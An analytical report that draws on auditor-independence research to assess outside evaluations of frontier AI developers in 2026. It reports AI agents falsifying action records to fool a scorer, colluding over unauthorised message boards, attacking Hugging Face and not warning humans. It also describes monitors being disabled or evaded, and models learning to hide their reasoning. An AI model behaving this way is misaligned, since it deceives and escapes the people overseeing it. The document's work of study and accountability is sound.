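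The study shows that ratings rose when the issuer became the customer, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches by Moody's and S&P and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. Perhaps paying issuers share more information, or their fees pay for more analysis. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't by itself explain why ratings rose only for some bonds, though extra information may matter most for those bonds. The evidence shows that who pays affects ratings, but leaves some doubt about whether issuer payment made S&P less truthful.

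Factory inspections offer a larger sample. Clothing and electronics brands have their suppliers audited for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations, and either the brand or the supplier pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory over time and controlled for the auditors' training, experience and other characteristics. Auditors reported about 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

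That effect is small compared with the one in Gujarat, perhaps because the factories had less control. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid for an audit usually couldn't seek a more lenient one. The brands' control also reduces the concern that cleaner factories might have volunteered to pay, which would skew the comparison. The auditing company told the researchers that brands didn't base the decision on a factory's record. But nobody assigned payment at random or went back to count the violations the auditors had missed, so some of the difference could reflect better conditions rather than leniency.

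The same data suggest that an auditor's familiarity with a factory affects the findings even when the payer stays the same. Audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Better-trained teams found more violations. A reader would struggle to tell from the report whether an auditor missed a problem because of money, habit or lack of skill.

### How honest auditors drift

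In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) were more concerned with professionals who sincerely believe they are doing nothing wrong than with those who knowingly report false results. They proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which pressure to favour the client builds so gradually that most auditors don't notice it. Managers hire the auditor and pay the fees, so the auditor has a reason to hope the client's accounts are acceptable. People tend to accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look harder for faults in evidence against it.

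An auditor who accepts a doubtful but defensible figure one year may find it harder to object to a slightly worse one the next, because objecting may mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake. Moore and colleagues (2010) described two psychological processes that would encourage the auditor to keep approving. People often bring their private beliefs into line with positions they have already taken, and they more easily recall arguments they have made for a position. Over time, the auditor may approve accounts they would have rejected at the start, while sincerely believing that they are being honest.

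Their first experiment tested part of this account on 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Each read five hypothetical cases, chosen because accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also valued the companies slightly more generously, but that difference was not statistically significant.

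The experiment involved no real client or fee, and its consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have made participants wary. Finding an effect under those conditions is some evidence that real relationships could have a larger one. But the experiment didn't follow anyone over several years, so it is better evidence that loyalty influences judgement than that judgement drifts gradually. It also had no correct answers to compare the judgements with, so those working for the investor may have been too strict, rather than the others too lenient.

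In a later experiment, volunteers advised the buyer or seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was close to that of a panel of experts. Across the later experiments, people's private judgements still leaned towards the side they had represented, which suggests that they believed their own biased estimates. But $3 is a small incentive, and the volunteers weren't professional auditors.

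If bias is mostly unconscious, threatening auditors with punishment may not help much. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the Enron scandal, criticised regulators for treating the problem as deliberate corruption. Stricter standards may not help much either. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, they believe very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

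Nelson, a critic of the 2006 paper, opposed this case for radical reform and argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their pessimism about incentives is somewhat at odds with the results in Gujarat, where auditors became much more accurate within two years. The most likely explanation is that the Gujarat auditors had been making up numbers, which people can stop doing as soon as it becomes unprofitable, whereas a sincere auditor may not realize that their view of an ambiguous case is biased.

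### Reputation and Arthur Andersen

Defenders of letting companies choose and pay their auditors reply that auditors have reputations to protect. Investors who lose money may sue, and a large audit firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one.

The best-known test of this argument is Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed after it restated its past profits, reducing them by $650 million. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 and the firm shut down, although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Scandal can evidently destroy a very large auditor, but this threat had not kept Andersen out of trouble. Before Enron, US regulators found that it had conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Another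 Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, later reduced its reported profits by $9 billion.

Moore and colleagues discussed these cases in 2006 as failures of auditor independence. The cases are good evidence that concern for reputation sometimes fails to keep auditors honest. They don't show how often it succeeds, because nobody writes about the audits in which a firm quietly refused to approve bad accounts. Andersen's collapse is also a messy example of market discipline, since a criminal prosecution contributed to it.

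Studying many ordinary audits is a better way to judge how often concern for reputation keeps auditors independent. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not be able to stay in business. Clients very much want to avoid these warnings, so if fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more from a client for other services, such as consulting, should have issued fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. They thought the results fitted the view that auditors' fear of losing their reputation or being sued outweighs the benefit of pleasing a client.

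Other studies have mixed results. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between non-audit fees and these warnings, and found that higher audit fees were associated with more of them. But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees were less likely to warn about distressed clients. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found a similar pattern around 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules. Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse audits, because an auditor who also advises a company may know better whether it will survive.

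*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises another possible explanation for the null results, which is that going-concern opinions are too weak a measure of audit quality to detect the effect. More basically, all the companies in these American studies chose and paid their own auditors, so the studies only compare clients that paid more with clients that paid less. If being chosen by the client made every auditor slightly too lenient, regardless of the fee, the comparison would miss it. The result from DeFond and colleagues is therefore a reason to doubt that larger fees lead American auditors to soften their warnings, but it doesn't show that letting a company choose its auditor is harmless.

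### A hypothetical calculation

Reputation should be enough to keep an auditor honest when the expected damage to it from hiding a problem exceeds the income the auditor expects to lose by reporting the problem. Suppose a client is worth $2 million a year to an auditor and would normally stay for five years, for a total of $10 million. The auditor has found a serious problem, and reporting it would make the client 40 percentage points more likely to dismiss the auditor immediately. The expected loss from reporting is therefore 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, without discounting future income.

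A false clean report avoids that loss, but suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it. If exposure costs the auditor *C* in lawsuits and lost business, the expected cost of lying is 0.1 × *C*. A purely self-interested auditor will be honest only if this exceeds $4 million, so *C* must exceed $40 million, which is four times what the client would have paid over the full five years.

With everything else unchanged, the required cost rises to $200 million if the chance of exposure is 2% and falls to $20 million if it is 20%. This is why the backchecks in Gujarat could matter so much, even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. They gave auditors good reason to expect that somebody would catch a false report.

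A firm also can't lose more than it has. Arthur Andersen had a worldwide business to lose, but an evaluator worth $5 million would expect to lose money by lying only if it thought the chance of exposure was at least 80%. The calculation leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest when lying would be profitable. It also leaves out unconscious bias, because an auditor who believes a mistaken report doesn't think there is anything to expose.

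### What carries over to AI

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of bias in AI audits than to its size. Letting a company choose its auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient in any industry, and AI developers have at least as much control over their evaluators as Gujarat's plants had over theirs. But the 29% of readings falsely reported as compliant in Gujarat is not an estimate of how often AI reports are wrong. Audits in Gujarat were cheap and many auditors apparently skipped the work, whereas AI evaluators mostly care about their subject and publish under their own names.

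AI's lack of settled standards also leaves more room for unconscious bias. The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant, which made false readings fairly easy to recognise once somebody repeated the measurement. AI evaluation is more like the experiment with unclear accounting cases than like pollution testing.

True outcomes are also harder to observe in AI than in accounting. Another team with access to the same version of a model could repeat an evaluation and catch careless or invented scores. But repeating the test wouldn't show whether it measured the right danger, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone finds out. An auditor's going-concern warning is much easier to judge in hindsight, because the company soon either fails or survives. The reassuring results from accounting are therefore less reassuring for AI, where a mistaken clean report is probably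 less likely to be exposed. Accountants also work under more detailed rules, and since 2002 a public board has inspected their audits in the United States.

Duflo and colleagues thought auditors have stronger reasons to protect their reputations in markets with few audit firms, which may help AI because it has only a few dozen evaluators. But they added that even very concentrated markets in the United States hadn't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. They also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An auditor would certainly need that time to learn a frontier developer's internal systems, but returning auditors may become more lenient, as they seemed to in the factory data.

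Better reports may not change what developers do. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while plants that expected no serious penalty hardly changed. The White House Accord contains no penalties, so a developer that gets a bad report under it has less to fear than the dirtiest plants did.

The same calculation could apply to an evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, if we replace the client's $10 million with five years of access to unreleased models that the evaluator couldn't get elsewhere.

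## Investigations on the company's terms: two METR exercises of 2026

A developer can't use fees to influence METR, but it still controls METR's access to models, records and staff. Two METR projects in 2026 show how much influence this control gives developers. One assessed four developers, and the other, carried out with Redwood Research, investigated a single incident at OpenAI. Most of the evidence about the projects' weaknesses comes from the evaluators themselves, who published the terms they had worked under.

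### The Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to non-public information, including its models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so it can repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

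METR could publish without the companies' approval, which it called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required approval for certain evaluation reports. Some of its findings were uncomfortable for the companies, including that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR added that the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also had access to the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

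METR nevertheless wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and readers can't check that judgement without seeing what the companies removed.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get four competitors into one study, but it weakens the pressure on the worst of them, because a developer with poor monitoring loses little if readers can't tell which one it is.

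The unflattering claims that METR left out are harder to assess. METR said it omitted some of them because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Any careful author does the same. This biases a report only if equally weak flattering claims stay in, and an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill has less reason to look for those.

### Reviewing a company's own case

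Seven months earlier, METR had worked with Anthropic in a different way, by criticising a report that Anthropic had written. In it, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called METR's criticism an "independent review".

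According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of its report and its planned redactions in August. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

Anthropic had to correct one of its answers to METR, which had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. A harmless-looking chain of thought is then weaker evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the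 pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. The episode is a good argument for letting outsiders ask follow-up questions, but it also shows how much METR depended on the company, because Anthropic itself made the correction after taking a second look. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

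METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but when it announced the review, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its own practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game them.

The Frontier Risk Report fixed part of this problem. METR ran its own tests and chose its own line of argument, rather than having to start from a case the company had written. But some of its evidence still came from company statements. For example, METR judged that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer on a closely related subject had been wrong the year before.

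METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports became more thorough over the same period. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR read five passages redacted from the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see which criticisms Anthropic answered by changing its report. In the 2025 review, METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three between versions, but readers saw only the later version.

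### What a silent exit hides

In the pilot, METR let each company withdraw silently until the company approved the use of its non-public information. That approval came after METR had written its private report, so a company could read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed what buyers can infer when a seller could prove the quality of its product but says nothing. Suppose everyone knows that four developers hold safety reports graded A, B, C and D. The developer with the A publishes. Readers then know that a silent developer has a B at best, so the developer with the B publishes to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower grade. The developer with the C publishes for the same reason. Only the D report stays unpublished, and readers can infer its grade.

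Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning can fail when the audience isn't sure the seller has anything to disclose. A developer hiding a D then looks the same as one that nobody has assessed. A silent exit agreed between the evaluator and the company creates this uncertainty.

Suppose 100 companies begin an assessment and half of them have bad findings. If 60% of those 50 leave silently, the public sees 50 good reports and 20 bad ones. Only about 29% of the published reports are bad, although the true share is 50%.

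A reader who had the list of all 100 companies could correct for this. In the example, only companies with bad findings leave, so the 30 missing companies must all have had bad findings. Without the list, the reader can't separate them from companies that never took part. Suppose another 300 companies never took part, and half of them would have had bad findings. Then 330 companies have no report, and 180 of them, or about 55%, had or would have had bad findings, so the lack of a report is barely evidence against a company.

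Some companies would leave for innocent reasons, such as the staff time required. If ten of the companies with good findings also dropped out, 40 would be missing, and 75% of them would have had bad findings. A public list would then lead readers to suspect those ten unfairly, and a company that feared this might refuse to join. That is the best argument for a silent exit in a voluntary pilot. A compromise would be to publish how many companies left but not their names. Readers would then know how far to distrust the overall picture without being able to accuse any particular company.

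The example exaggerates the problem for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, four of the largest of which stayed in METR's pilot. If one of those four had left, readers would probably have noticed its absence, but they couldn't have known whether it had left, declined or never been invited. The option to leave could also affect the results even if no company used it. METR knew while drafting that a harsh private report might lead a company to withdraw, and a report on three companies would have been less useful than one on four.

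### Six days at OpenAI

The second project concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no payment for the investigation.

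They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question of whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was informative. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the task requires, and agents given impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. The question also suited OpenAI, because the answer puts some of the blame on the test.

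The agreement left out several less comfortable questions. The investigators couldn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreement also omitted three topics that METR had earlier publicly proposed for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

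OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but too narrow for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, and both fell largely outside the investigation.

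The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and a partial copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They asked for more, and received the complete set of about 1.2 million message-board entries late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a much broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time, and invited them back for two more days.

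On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts it had supplied covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Its staff had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For a third visit, in mid-August, the company provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators repeated their test and found the likely author of 99 messages out of 100.

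The extra data changed the findings. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every example they found was a small and obvious attempt, apparently meant to fool the test's automated scorer. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified records, and a report written after the planned two days would probably have left them out.

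The investigators couldn't use the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out an obvious experiment, which was to give the same model a slightly different task and see whether it behaved the same way.

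The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues reported that it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time and that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its account didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have. They also thought the work would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

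The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators used the credits only to do the work, so they weren't a fee, but they gave OpenAI another way to control the investigation. The company limited how much text the investigators could process per minute and, at their request, raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. If it had refused, they would have done much less analysis in the same number of days on site.

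### What the investigation added

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less by stealing the answers. The agents understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. The investigators also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

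It is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned without outsiders. OpenAI published its own account the same day. It drew partly on the investigation, and the investigators hadn't seen it beforehand. The investigators' clearest contribution was showing that the first transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity, which OpenAI confirmed only after the investigators had run their test. A company's staff may not notice such a gap because they already believe they know which records matter.

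### Was it independent?

Critics argued that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the same people next time, which the critics thought gave it broad editorial control. They thought OpenAI had gained the publicity of an outside inquiry without submitting to one. Others complained about the size of the team and the narrow questions. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period their records covered.

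The investigators conceded part of this in their report. They wrote that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their substantive conclusions and said OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set a strong precedent. METR's *Featured Research* page labels the investigation a "Partnership", which is a more accurate description than the "independent" in its title.

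The publication terms were also weaker than those METR had obtained in the spring. In June, between the two projects, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the text.

| Project | Company's power over the text | What METR says changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
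| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of its own non-public information, but no approval of the report | Redactions, plus minor edits for accuracy or added information |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval | Nothing in the conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Redactions, plus edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

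A company's formal power over a text is evidently a poor guide to how much the company will change it. OpenAI had the right to approve the June evaluation and apparently used that right sparingly. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to protect confidential information. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI also had little reason to object, because METR concluded that the model's capabilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art.

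The Hugging Face report was much more embarrassing, and it is the only one of the four whose evaluators reported changing its emphasis and tone after the company's feedback. Some of those edits may have been improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the investigators did, but readers can't tell because they have only the final version. OpenAI also limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, citing intellectual property, although the private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

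Of the six points of control, OpenAI gave up payment but kept a large say over scope, access, publication and continuation. The critics are right that the investigation wasn't independent in the usual sense. That doesn't make its answers to the seven questions unreliable, because to hide an agent's activity from the final test, OpenAI would have had to consistently remove the agent's transcript, its messages and other agents' references to them across more than a million records. The larger risk is that people will read a careful account of what the agents did as a verdict on how OpenAI had supervised them, a subject the agreement excluded from the investigation.

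If the investigators had withdrawn in protest, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. They would also have lost their main leverage, which was their ability to say what they hadn't seen. Their first two drafts said plainly that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI responded both times by inviting them back, the second time with far more data. A company that wants credit for an outside investigation has a reason to fill a gap that the investigators are going to mention. This works only if they are free to mention it, and OpenAI had agreed at the start that they could describe the broad scope and terms of their work.

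## Embedded evaluators: what was pledged and what was agreed

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and only because they were invited back twice. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a more lasting place inside their companies. Dario Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

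These phrases cover only publication and access, two of the six points of control. They do not specify who picks the evaluators, who sets their questions, who pays them or how long they stay.

Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions the same month, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The reported pledges don't mention retaliation, which for an evaluator would mostly mean losing access or not being invited back.

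### The October negotiations

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, several weeks after the pledges. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

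The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure would reduce leaks, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening, and a field of a few dozen organisations has few people to spare for exclusive postings.

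Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

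Anthropic's reply does not rule out that some discussions fit the description, and OpenAI's does not rule out control over parts of a text. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they matter more here because the confidential information is often the evidence of danger.

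Anthropic's separate terms for new evaluators make some sense as a security measure, because it doesn't yet know how they handle secrets, but they are bad for independence. A new evaluator needs approval to publish while Anthropic is deciding whether to trust it with more. If it writes a harsh report and doesn't advance, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic objected to the quality of its work or to its conclusions. The evaluators who eventually get full publication rights will be those whose early reports Anthropic has already read and approved.

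### What Anthropic agreed

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR that come close to Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

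METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

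Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has the least settled position. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October Anthropic described the partnership as still in progress, covering model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. It said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. As a newcomer, Faculty will presumably need Anthropic's approval to publish.

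Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. His firm's commercial ties make its reports harder to trust. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out, for example, holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Yet CNBC reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and Accenture separately promotes Anthropic's products. Anthropic might not count a fee as funding, but a rule that excluded research grants while allowing consulting contracts would do little to protect independence.

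Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR and bank inspectors also differ in power, since a bank can't choose its regulator.

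METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an early example of what such access can produce. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with wide uncertainty, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR published these conclusions even though they were probably uncomfortable for Anthropic. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also told readers that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing.

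Amodei had promised a right to publish key findings, so the removal of these facts is awkward. Removing facts is different from editing conclusions, and METR was free to say that facts had been removed. Still, readers who doubt the claim about bottlenecks have nothing to check it against. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of teaching others to go faster, but these reasons don't obviously fit the categories of redaction reported in October. The full list of categories may be longer, or the study, which had been under way for months, may have run partly on older terms.

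### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's initial idea of outside assessment was narrower. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. Earlier that year, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported findings from outside assessments in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

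OpenAI gave outside evaluators deeper access from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the software that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had an escort on site and used devices that "never left the premises". They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

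The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report from this exercise and gave the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently that it had done so. They published it on 22 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI's assurance that evaluators can disclose major redactions. The terms dated from July, and METR and Redwood expected more openness in future, so the assurance may describe a newer policy.

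On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the parties' announcements with those in Mother Jones and in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site. A dash means none of these accounts specifies the term.

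| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging training runs, improving alignment |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
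| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI approves them in advance; Apollo can ask for others | – | OpenAI approves them in advance | – |
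| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Payment | OpenAI supplies computing; fee – | METR takes no fee | OpenAI supplies computing; fee – | – |

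According to a Stan Ventures article on the 2025 statement, OpenAI's general policy is to give assessors funding or subsidised computing and never to make either depend on a favourable result. An evaluator may still hope to be hired again, and readers could better judge that incentive if each report from the November agreements stated the fee.

All four agreements concern models during training or internal use, which is an improvement on a few days of testing before launch. Zvi's main complaint about the scope is that no one will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. Transluce comes closest to doing this, since its planned second assessment would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions.

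### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer: that training didn't reward it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Staff who ran the training could help a great deal with the first claim, but Apollo can publish what they say only under a special rule.

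Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can check the training records and publish if it independently establishes the fact. Otherwise it needs a formal attestation, in which OpenAI vouches for the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

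There is a decent case for this rule. An engineer may be wrong or may not know all the facts, and a company probably takes more care over a formal statement than its staff do in conversation. The reported right to disclose a refusal also makes the rule much better than a silent exit, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

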